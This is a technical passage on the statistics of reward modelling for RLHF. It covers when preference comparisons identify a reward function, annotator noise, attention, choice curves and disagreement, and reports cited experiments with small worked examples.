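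Overlap is a stronger requirement than full rank. With a linear reward, comparisons between replies with religiosity 0 and 1 also determine the value of religiosity 0.5. If the reward can be any function, annotators have to compare replies at 0.5 too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Assuming a linear reward is one way to relax the overlap requirement.

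Preference data often lack overlap because the people who judge the responses also write the prompts. In HH-RLHF, some annotators wrote ordinary requests and judged helpfulness, while others wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and judged harmlessness. The dataset therefore has no helpfulness judgments for the provocative prompts and no harmlessness judgments for the ordinary ones.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an extended version of HH-RLHF in which other researchers had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations of prompt type and objective. They drew training sets of 30,000 comparisons, split equally between the two objectives, and varied how often the prompt type matched the annotator's objective. Prompt type and objective are unrelated when they match 50% of the time, and the training set has the same structure as the original data when they match 100% of the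 time.

They trained three kinds of reward model on fixed features from Llama-3-8B. All three received the annotator's objective but not the prompt type. The base model takes the objective as an additional input. The multihead model computes a shared representation of the text and then applies a separate output network for each objective. The adversarial model adds a network that predicts the objective from the shared representation, and training adjusts the representation to make that prediction fail. The table gives accuracy on inconsistent cases, in which prompt type and objective do not match.

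| Prompt type matches objective | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

At full correlation between prompt type and objective, all three models have an accuracy below 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. The multihead model gains 2.9 points over the base model when prompt type and objective are unrelated, but only 0.4 points at 90% correlation, and it does slightly worse than the base model at 100%. The adversarial model gains most at 80%. The improved architectures made better use of the overlap in the data but did not make up for missing overlap. The 90% and 100% conditions differ by only 3,000 comparisons, which raise the adversarial model's accuracy by 5.4 points.

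On consistent cases, the multihead model's accuracy rose from 66.0% to 67.9% as the overlap disappeared. A developer who held out a random part of the original data for validation would see only consistent cases, and would wrongly conclude that the dataset with no overlap was the best. The labels for inconsistent cases are synthetic, so the exact percentages may not hold for human annotators, but the original dataset does lack these combinations.

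### Underspecification in neural reward models

So far the features have been fixed. A neural reward model usually learns its features during training, so there is no single matrix X to inspect. A large network can also represent many reward functions that fit the comparisons equally well, though training returns only one. If the developer freezes the features and starts the final layer at zero, each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the rows of X, so the weights never gain a component in the null space. If the whole network trains, the result also depends on the network's initial representations.

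Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) cites a study by D'Amour and colleagues, who found that models trained with different random seeds performed similarly on familiar data but varied widely on unfamiliar data.

*Helping or Herding?* showed the same thing for reward models in 2023. The researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times on the same preference data. For each task and size, the 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, both on summaries and on helpful dialogue. Reward models also gave lower scores to responses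 chosen by a model with a different pretraining seed than to those chosen by a model with the same seed. This gap persisted in larger models, and training a policy against one reward model made the disagreements worse.

Some disagreement remains even when the models have the same pretraining. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward heads trained on a shared Gemma-2B-IT model with the same dataset. The heads gave different rewards to the same responses, and constant offsets could not explain the differences.

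The base model can affect which values a reward model scores highly. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of two models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom".

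Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. They compared how the models ranked words about relationships, such as "family", and words about individual achievement, such as "success". With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models narrowed only during about the first third of training. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. The gap was still striking in a pair that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team used a regularizer that preserves the base model's ability to generate text.

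Since more comparisons narrowed the gap between Gemma and Llama, the data probably contain some evidence about these values. The gap is then at least partly an estimation problem, in which the base model acts like a strong prior. One-word answers are also very unlike the responses in the training data, so the test is severe.

How a model computes the reward also matters. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models that have a separate linear output layer with DPO's implicit reward, which comes from the language model's own probabilities. The two can share the same data, loss function and language model, but the implicit version relied more on superficial cues in the particular words and often generalized worse when the wording changed.

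### Whether good representations justify extrapolation

Reward models may be reliable beyond their training pairs because pretraining on a vast amount of text gives a language model features that apply across topics, such as politeness, relevance and risk of harm. If people's preferences depend on a modest number of these features, and each of them varies in the training data, a reward model should also predict preferences correctly on topics that no annotator saw.

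Some evidence supports each part of this argument. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found a small set of preferences that accounts for choices across many topics. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) showed that frozen features from models of images and text support strong reward models with only a linear output layer. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found that reward models trained to prefer harmful responses in narrow areas of advice, including home safety, law and sport, also preferred harmful responses to open-ended general questions. A benign control, trained in the same way to prefer polite responses, showed no such transfer.

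However, a preference learned on one topic can transfer to another where it is wrong. Annotators who prefer blunt answers about sport may want gentle ones about grief, and comparisons about sport provide no evidence either way. A small set of preferences found in existing datasets also cannot include a preference about something that never varied in them.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* that a deep reward model's choices approach the best possible ones as comparisons accumulate, if the true reward is smooth. The guarantee is for prompts from the training distribution. One term in their bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−β/(d + 2β)), where N is the number of comparisons, d is the number of input dimensions and β measures smoothness. With β = 1, halving this term takes 16 times as many comparisons in 2 dimensions and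 4,096 times as many in 10. Assuming smoothness therefore helps only if the representation has already reduced the problem to a few dimensions.

Direct tests have given discouraging results. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on diverse preferences by having each rank one preferred response above three alternatives. The best model succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The models in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment used features from a capable language model but did little better than chance on combinations missing from the training data. Fine-tuning can also damage good features. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) proposes keeping the reward model's internal representation close to that of a frozen pretrained model, and tests whether preferences learned in one domain then transfer better to others.

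The grief example suggests why good features are not enough. A perfect representation would include religiosity as a feature, but it would not determine the weight b. A less tidy representation might place religious replies close to warm ones. If warm replies won among the secular pairs, the reward model would then predict that prayers win too, and it would predict this whether the annotators' b was +2 or −2. Extrapolating to new combinations of features that varied separately in the data is much more reasonable than extrapolating to a feature that never varied.

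A few comparisons between responses that differ in the relevant feature help more than a better representation. If 100 annotators from the half of the population with b = +2 each compared a religious reply with an equally detailed secular one, the typical 95% confidence interval for b would be about 1.4 to 2.6.

### An audit procedure

Most of the following checks use only the responses, so a developer can run them before paying for any labels.

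1. List the features that matter for the intended use, and score every compared response on each of them. A language model can do the scoring, with people checking a sample. Include combinations with the type of prompt, such as conciseness in creative writing.
2. For each feature, calculate the share of pairs in which the two responses differ. If the share is zero, the weight on that feature is unidentified, however many responses have the feature.
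3. Calculate the rank of the feature-difference matrix. If it is lower than the number of features, the null space shows which weights, or which combinations of weights, the comparisons leave open.
4. Divide each column that varies by its standard deviation and calculate the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix. Before there are any labels, set every pᵢ to 1/2. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues show which features the comparisons barely separate.
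5. Collect pairs of responses like those the reward model will have to score in use. For each feature difference x, first check that x is a combination of the rows of X. If it is, xᵀI⁻¹x is the variance of the predicted difference in reward, with the pseudoinverse in place of I⁻¹ if I has a zero eigenvalue.

Suppose the developer has 10,000 comparisons of secular replies, in which quality and length have a correlation of 0.95. The fourth step gives these results:

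| Direction | Eigenvalue | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Quality and length together | 4,875 | 0.014 |
| Quality against length | 125 | 0.089 |
| Religiosity | 0 | infinite |

Movva and colleagues offer a way to find features that the developer did not think of. They train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two responses' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their text. The autoencoder is a network that represents each difference as a combination of a few features from a learned list, in their case about four out of 32. A language model then describes each feature in words. Across seven datasets, a simple regression on these features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices. But the autoencoder learns only from differences that occur in the pairs, so it would never list religiosity in the grief example, and the developer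 has to think of such missing features independently.

The rank can also be misleading if the developer uses a neural network's features. With 4,096 coordinates, almost any two texts differ slightly in every one, so a large dataset will usually have full rank even if no pair differs in anything religious. Scoring errors have the same effect when the features are a short named list. If a language model wrongly marks 1% of secular replies as religious, about 2% of pairs will appear to differ in religiosity, and the fitted weight will reflect only those errors.

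## Separating reward from noise, attention and the assumed choice curve

Most of the calculations so far assume that annotators choose according to the logistic curve. If they follow another curve, pay uneven attention or judge something other than the reward the developer intends, the same votes imply different rewards. The developer can sometimes resolve this ambiguity by choosing better pairs, but may have to ask annotators a different kind of question.

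### Logit and probit curves

Gumbel noise gives the logistic curve, and normally distributed noise gives the probit curve. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that each assumption about the noise leads to a different training objective. The two curves can be compared by choosing the unit of reward so that a response with a one-unit advantage wins 60% of the time under both.

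| Difference in reward | Win rate, logit | Win rate, probit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 69.4% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 89.7% |
| 10 | 98.3% | 99.4% |

If annotators pick the better response 60% of the time when two responses differ by one unit, then at ten units they pick the worse one about 1.7% of the time under the logit curve and 0.6% under the probit curve. If every compared pair differs by exactly one unit, no number of votes can separate the curves. Pairs that differ by two units can separate them in principle, but even a developer who knew the 60% figure exactly would need about 360,000 votes on such pairs before the gap between the two predictions matched the 95% margin of error. At ten units, about 500 votes would be enough. Policy training tends to produce responses that differ widely from the compared ones, which is where the curves disagree.

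The choice of curve can change which response gets the higher reward. Suppose each extra unit of detail adds one unit of reward, and a reply with one more unit of detail wins 60% of comparisons. Suppose also that a reply without a dangerous medical error beats an equally detailed reply with the error 99% of the time. Avoiding the error is then worth 11.3 units of reward under the logit curve and 9.2 under the probit curve. If the dangerous reply has ten extra units of detail, it scores below the safe reply under the logit curve and above it under the probit curve. This is a failure of support because the data doesn't include a comparison of those two replies, and the developer can fix it by asking annotators to compare them.

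### Maximum score estimation

In 1975 Charles Manski proposed the maximum score estimator, which does not need a choice curve. It picks the feature weights that correctly predict the winner in as many comparisons as possible. It assumes only that the better response wins more than half the time or, formally, that the noise has a median of zero for every pair. The amount of noise can vary from pair to pair, so annotators may be careful about some topics and careless about others.

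*Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013) describes the drawbacks of assuming so little. The method determines the weights only up to a common scale. It can predict which response will win a majority, but not by how much. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as many comparisons instead of the usual four. Joel Horowitz's smoothed version from 1992 converges faster, under extra smoothness assumptions.

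The method also needs varied comparisons. Suppose annotators value one unit of warmth as much as c units of detail. The developer pairs a warm reply with a more detailed one that has one unit less warmth. If the detailed reply wins a majority when it has two extra units of detail but loses when it has one, c lies between 1 and 2. More votes on the same pairs do not narrow this range, because the method treats a 55% majority and a 95% majority alike. Adding pairs that differ by 1.5 units of detail halves the range. If c is 5 and the largest difference in detail is three units, the developer learns only that c is greater than 3.

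Manski's 1985 proof that the method identifies the weights therefore requires one feature that affects choices and varies continuously over a wide range. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) gives the strict version of this requirement, in which the feature can take any value regardless of the other features' values. If all the features take only a few values, the weights are generally only partially identified, as *Sharp and Robust Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2023) explains. For text, length is one of the few features that a developer can vary almost continuously, but annotators may stop valuing extra length long before the range is wide enough.

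The developer can partly check the median assumption. *A Consistent Bootstrap Procedure for the Maximum Score Estimator* (2011) states that, under this assumption, some set of weights never favors the response that loses the majority vote. If no such weights exist, either the assumption or the list of features is wrong. The check requires many votes on each pair, because a single vote does not reveal the majority.

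### Preference optimization with an unknown curve

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes more than Manski but less than Bradley and Terry. The choice curve is unknown, but it is the same for every pair. The goal is the best policy π within a fixed Kullback-Leibler distance of the starting model π₀. By the earlier formula for the trained policy, differences in reward are proportional to differences in log(π/π₀), so

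P(a chosen over b) = Ψ( log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − log[π(b)/π₀(b)] ),

where Ψ is the unknown increasing curve. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the two responses affect the choice only through one number, the index in the outer brackets. DPO uses the same index but sets Ψ to the logistic curve.

If no two pairs shared a response, the developer could stretch the large reward differences, adjust Ψ to match and fit the votes equally well. Comparing responses A, B and C to one prompt in all three pairs limits this freedom, because the reward difference between A and C must equal the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the win rate of A over C is the value of Ψ at twice the difference that produces a 60% win rate. Kallus proves that if the support contains enough overlapping triples, with sufficiently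 varied differences, only the overall scale remains undetermined. The scale does not matter here, because the developer fixes how far the policy may move from the starting model.

Drawing both responses independently from the starting model meets the theorem's coverage condition. But the result on policy error also assumes a minimum probability for every response the starting model can write. For long texts that minimum is tiny, so the guarantee is of little use for responses the model almost never writes.

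In simulations with 1,000 preference pairs, Kallus moved the true choice curve gradually away from the logistic. At the extreme, the better option had only a 51% chance of being chosen when its reward was 0.5 higher, but a 99% chance when it was 2.5 higher. DPO got worse as the curve moved away from the logistic. A method that estimated the curve while training the policy did best throughout. An experiment with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, had results in the same direction, but it had only four replications and took its "true" rewards from another reward model. Neither experiment measured how far human choices depart from the logistic curve.

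A developer can test whether any single choice curve fits all the comparisons. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, every increasing curve that treats the two responses symmetrically implies that A beats C at least 70% of the time. Repeated votes on each pair among three responses can contradict this, and the fitted rewards can then be badly wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an artificial example with four responses, two of which share a trait. The average log-odds favor the responses with the trait, yet the best Bradley-Terry fit gives them a lower average reward. Changing the curve would not help, because the preferences contain a cycle.

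### Gaussian rewards and anchor questions

Some responses divide people more than others, but the Bradley-Terry model gives all of them the same amount of noise. A Gaussian reward model gives each response a mean reward r and a spread s. The probability that a beats b is then

Φ( (r(a) − r(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Votes on pairs cannot determine both the means and the spreads. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that every choice probability stays the same if we add the same constant to all the means, or multiply all the means and spreads by the same positive number. A gap of 1 between two responses with spreads of 1 gives a win rate of 76%, and so does a gap of 10 with spreads of 10. Both the constant and the multiplier can differ from prompt to prompt. With three responses, fixing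 both still leaves four unknowns and only three win rates to determine them.

The limitation lies in the feedback format, so the remedy is a new kind of question. Annotators judge each response on its own against two thresholds, for example whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the share of people who answer yes to each question. Then

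s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

Suppose the developer places the thresholds at 0 and 2 and asks about two replies to the grieving user.

| Reply | Acceptable | Excellent | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 90% | 30% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Religious | 70% | 50% | 2.0 | 3.8 |

The religious reply has the higher mean, but three times as many people find it unacceptable.

Fang and colleagues prove that two anchors identify the mean and spread for every response in the support of the anchor questions. If annotators rate no religious replies, for example, the mean and spread of those replies stay unknown. The thresholds must also mean the same to all annotators and across all prompts. The anchors then also fix the offsets between prompts.

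The numbers in the table predict that the religious reply wins 56% of direct comparisons, which pairwise votes can check. A very different result would show that the normal distribution is wrong, that people's reactions to the two replies are not independent, or that ratings and choices do not reflect the same reward. The last possibility is a concern because *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites experiments, going back to 1971, in which people chose A over B but rated B higher.

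Anchors improved accuracy in most of the reported comparisons. When Fang and colleagues trained models on the MultiPref dataset, the Gaussian model scored 73.2% on the standard RewardBench test without anchors and between 78.4% and 82.1% with them. On a second benchmark, one anchored version scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. To create the anchor labels, the researchers scored each response with existing reward models and language models acting as judges, then applied fixed cutoffs. These labels add information about quality but not about how much people disagree, so the gains may have little to do with identification.

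### Attention and default answers

The inattentive annotators described in the first section create a harder problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* writes the log-odds that an annotator chooses a over b as

log-odds = default + attention × (r(a) − r(b)),

where attention is zero or positive. Both the default and the attention can differ from pair to pair. A win rate of 62% corresponds to log-odds of 0.5. These could come from a reward difference of 0.5 with attention of 1 and no default. They could also come from a difference of 5 with attention of 0.1, or from a difference of −2 with attention of 1 and a default of 2.5. In the last case, annotators usually choose the worse response.

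If all defaults are zero and attention is positive, the comparisons identify which response is better, but not by how much. If attention is also the same for every pair, they identify the rewards up to scale. Randomizing the order of the responses removes defaults that depend on position, but not a habit of choosing the longer or more confident answer.

Uneven attention can mislead a Bradley-Terry model even without defaults. In an example from the same paper, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators find B and C easy to tell apart but pay little attention to the other pairs. A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The better response in each pair wins most of the comparisons, but the best fit ranks B above A, with rewards of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

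The developer can detect this case by adding the log-odds around the triangle. They sum to zero if the Bradley-Terry model holds, and here they sum to 2. With 100 votes on each of three fairly even pairs, the standard error of the sum is about 0.35. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* ran a similar test on 15,001 votes between 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing them. The best-fitting rewards left 4.2% of the variation in log-odds unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). Counting ties as half wins weakened the result to p = 0.06. Pooling votes from different people and prompts could also produce the excess, as could a choice curve that is not logistic. Passing the test would not rule out defaults, because a consistent liking for a familiar format affects votes exactly as a higher reward would.

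The paper recommends increasing attention on the comparisons that matter most and recording response times. A developer could test the effect of attention by giving a random half of the annotators more time or expert help with the same pairs. If the help raises attention without changing the annotators' defaults, the log-odds move toward the truly better response. If one response's share of choices then rises from 50% to 80%, the pair was hard to judge rather than tied. The assumption about defaults is difficult to check, since help can also steer people toward an answer.

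Response times provide evidence about how much two options differ. In a study of 25 people judging which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, the average response took 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses such times to recover the average preference of anonymous annotators with varied preferences. Its model assumes that everyone gathers evidence until reaching the same threshold, then answers. If a hurried annotator has a lower threshold, the developer could mistake haste for a strong preference. Standard preference datasets for language models do not yet include response times.

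### Judging outcomes or decisions

When annotators compare sequences of actions, such as a robot's movements, the developer must also make an assumption about what they are judging. Most researchers assume that people judge outcomes, measured by the sum of the rewards in each sequence. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people judge regret, which is how far each decision falls short of the best one available. The two can differ, since buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

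What comparisons can reveal depends on whether people judge outcomes or decisions. Suppose a safe action always gives 0, and a gamble gives either −10 or W with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking only if W is above 10. Someone who judges outcomes without error prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether W is 9 or 11. Someone who judges decisions by regret prefers either result of the gamble to the safe result when W is 11, and the safe result to either when W is 9. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify the best policies. To learn whether the gamble is worth taking from people who judge outcomes, the developer would have to ask about the gamble itself, with its odds.

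Comparing outcomes in clips of equal length also cannot reveal a constant added to the reward for every step. The constant matters when a task can end early, because the best policy finishes quickly if each step adds −1 but avoids finishing if each step adds +1. Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the constant.

Knox and colleagues tested which assumption describes people better by teaching participants the rewards in a delivery game and collecting 1,812 choices from 50 of them. The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the outcome model and 0.69 for guessing. The test depends on knowing the true reward, which a developer training a reward model doesn't know.

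Others take positions between the two. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy add the person's estimate of the value of the final state to the rewards in the clip. *SP3O* (2026) assumes that people can foresee how the policy they are watching would continue, but not that they know the best policy.

Another approach is to influence how annotators judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to follow either the outcome model or the regret model, and both groups' choices moved toward the model they had learned. Only the outcome model training carried over to a different game. Changing the wording of the question had significant effects only for some models and settings. The two models largely coincide for single replies from a language model, so the choice between them matters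 mainly for agents and long conversations.

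## Reading disagreement in anonymous pairwise votes

Suppose the developer in the grief example now has annotators compare a religious reply with an equally detailed secular one. Half the population picks the religious reply 88% of the time and the other half picks it 12% of the time, so the vote splits 50–50, as it would if b were 0 for everyone. A reward model fitted to these votes gives both replies the same reward.

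### Three explanations for an even split

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what anonymous votes on a single pair can reveal, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model or any other choice curve. In their model, a person on each occasion strictly prefers the religious reply, strictly prefers the secular reply, or has no strict preference. Someone with no strict preference who must choose picks either reply with equal probability.

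For each person, let a be the probability of having no strict preference. Let m be the probability of strictly preferring the religious reply minus the probability of strictly preferring the secular one. Three numbers then describe the population:

- **Aggregate preference (μ)** is the average of m.
- **Persistent disagreement (τ)** is the variance of m between people.
- **The share with no strict preference (α)** is the average of a.

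The religious reply wins with probability (1 + μ)/2. Unlimited votes therefore identify μ, but neither τ nor α appears in the formula. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the votes fit every combination of τ and α for which

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²,

and no other combination. The limits arise because m can never be larger in size than 1 − a. Someone who has no strict preference 40% of the time can favor one reply by at most 60 percentage points. Averaging this over the population gives the limit on α. The limit on τ follows because m² is never larger than |m|, so the average of m² is at most 1 − α.

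When the vote is even, μ is 0 and the region is largest. Three extreme populations lie at its corners, and the grief example lies on one edge.

| Population | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, with a strict preference that is equally likely to go either way each time | 0 | 0 |
| Half always prefer the religious reply and half always prefer the secular one | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody ever has a strict preference | 0 | 1 |
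| The grief example | 0.58 | 0 |

In the grief example, m is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76 for half the population and −0.76 for the other half, so τ is 0.76², or about 0.58. The upper limits on α and τ are much lower when votes are lopsided. If 95% of votes go to one reply, α is at most 0.1 and τ is at most 0.19.

The right response depends on which population the developer has. If everyone wavers, either reply is acceptable. If there are two fixed camps, the assistant should find out what the user wants before offering a prayer. If nobody has a strict preference, the developer may need to ask annotators a more specific question. Saravanan and colleagues prove that any test based only on anonymous votes must be wrong at least half the time in one of two populations with the same μ, so its worst-case error rate is no lower than a coin flip's.

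This result applies to one pair at a time. A developer who trusts the logistic curve can learn more by combining different pairs. In the grief example, a religious reply with one more unit of detail than the secular reply wins 55% of the time, whereas it would win 62% of the time if b were 0 for everyone. This gap is evidence of disagreement only if the curve is right.

### Asking the same person twice

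Suppose the developer shows the same pair to each annotator on two occasions. In the grief example, two different people disagree 50% of the time. One person disagrees with their own earlier answer 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

τ = 2 × (disagreement between two people − disagreement of one person with themselves),

which gives 2 × (0.50 − 0.21) = 0.58. Both rates include the randomness in individual answers, and the subtraction removes it. If everyone wavers, both rates are 50% and τ is 0. If people belong to two fixed camps, nobody changes their answer and τ is 1.

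With 100 annotators who each answer twice, the standard error of τ is about 0.08, provided the developer already knows the vote share accurately. Collecting this many labels for every pair would be expensive, but the formula also holds for averages over many pairs. A developer can therefore estimate the average persistent disagreement in a dataset from a random sample of pairs, each with two labels from one annotator and one from another.

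All the experiments in the paper are synthetic. In one, 360 response pairs are divided equally into three groups, where the votes mostly reflect noise, persistent disagreement or a lack of strict preferences, respectively. The vote shares have the same distribution in all three groups, so anonymous votes alone can't be used to distinguish them. Repeated questions identify the pairs with persistent disagreement, and a "no preference" option identifies the pairs where many people have no preference. Sorting all three groups reliably requires both. The experiment checks the algebra, but it doesn't test whether real annotators follow the model, because the simulated ones were designed to.

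The formula assumes that a person's two answers are independent once their preferences are fixed. Real annotators may violate this assumption because they remember their first answer. Suppose everyone wavers evenly between two responses, but 30% of annotators remember their first answer and repeat it. The rate at which annotators contradict themselves falls from 50% to 35%, and the estimate of τ rises from 0 to 0.30.

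The developer can reduce this bias by waiting before the repeat, hiding the earlier answer and reversing the order of the responses. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a test in which people rated how similar two responses were, then rated them again after a long delay with the order reversed. No repeated rating differed from the original by more than one point on a five-point scale.

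Preferences may be less stable than judgments of similarity. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten participants returned after three days and preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Nobody else judged the same pairs, so these figures do not give a value for τ. This small sample suggests that people change their minds often enough to account for a good deal of disagreement in ordinary preference data.

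Annotators can disagree persistently because they interpret the question differently, even if they share the same values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of annotators asked to pick the more helpful response. One takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both answer consistently, so the repeat test counts their disagreement as persistent. Clearer instructions might remove it, and personalizing the assistant in response would be a mistake. The developer can look for such cases by asking annotators how they understood the question, or by testing statistically whether different groups interpret it differently.

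Developers who discard annotators for contradicting themselves risk removing a point of view along with the noise. The same paper shows this using PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than more consistent ones. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

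### Letting annotators decline to choose

If annotators may answer "no preference", the share who do so is α, and the difference between the shares choosing each response is μ. A developer can't determine τ from these answers alone, so measuring all three numbers also requires repeated questions. A single "no preference" button groups people who find the replies equally good with people who think a prayer and practical advice cannot be ranked. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons identify the share of annotators in each group. If annotators can also decline on a repeated question, the developer learns whether the same people tend to decline each time.

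People choose a tie fairly often when they have the option. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of 821 judgments were ties. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1% on Chatbot Arena among pairs of language models with nearly even results, and lower rates when one model was clearly better. These rates are far too low for a lack of preference alone to explain most even votes, but high enough to matter if a developer discards ties. If 40% of people prefer one response, 30% prefer the other and 30% have no preference, dropping the ties raises the lead from 10 percentage points to about 14.

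The measured share of people with no preference depends on the interface, because someone with a slight preference may click "no preference" when that is easier than deciding. With further assumptions, three-option questions can also help recover the full distribution of preferences.

Forced choices are even less informative when people without a preference are not equally likely to pick either reply. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer the longer reply, 40% prefer the shorter one, and the other 30% have no preference but pick the longer one out of habit. The longer reply wins 60% of the votes, although more people prefer the shorter one. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if the developer does not know how people without a preference choose, anonymous votes do not identify even μ. An explicit "no preference" option solves this problem if people use it honestly.

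### What one reward model learns from a mixed population

Most developers fit a single reward model to everyone's votes. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) ask what such a model learns when choices depend on "hidden context", meaning information the model does not receive as input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator applied.

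If annotators compare every pair equally often, and the model can give each response any reward, the Bradley-Terry fit provably ranks responses by their Borda count. This is the average probability that a response beats the others, and it corresponds to a well-known voting rule. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Responses with higher rewards have more predicted wins, so the responses that actually win more must receive higher rewards.

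A developer might prefer to rank responses by average reward, which accounts for how much people care. The two rankings match if individual deviations from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. The grief example violates this condition because people disagree strongly about religious replies but not at all about secular ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. A minority may need the information to afford college. The average reward is higher if the assistant mentions the grant, but most votes favor leaving it out, so training makes the assistant mention it less.

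"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" tested the effect of hidden criteria with the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF. The test prompts were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness labels 4%, and one trained on both 25%.

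Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response. When responses were scored by a very low point in their distributions, the best version preferred the harmful answer only 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model trained on both sets of labels. As with the Gaussian reward model, the spread of each fitted distribution depends partly on the model's assumptions.

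### How the choice of comparisons changes the ranking

A response's Borda count depends on which responses it is compared with. Suppose 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, the other 45% rank them B, C, A, and everyone votes according to their ranking. If annotators compare only A and B, A wins 55% of the votes and gets the higher reward. If they compare all three pairs equally often, B gets the highest reward.

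| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Adding C to the dataset raises B's fitted reward relative to A's, even though nobody's opinion of A and B has changed. This happens because everyone ranks B above C, but only 55% rank A above C. If A's reward is set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. The model then predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, although A wins 55% of the votes between them.

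Pukdee and colleagues proved that the training loss weights each pair in proportion to how often it appears. A gets the highest reward only when more than 69% of all comparisons are between A and B, assuming the developer divides the rest equally between the two pairs that include C. The threshold arises because one set of rewards cannot reproduce all three win rates, so the proportions of the dataset determine which errors the model makes. Unlimited votes would not change this, nor is it a failure of support, since annotators compared every pair.

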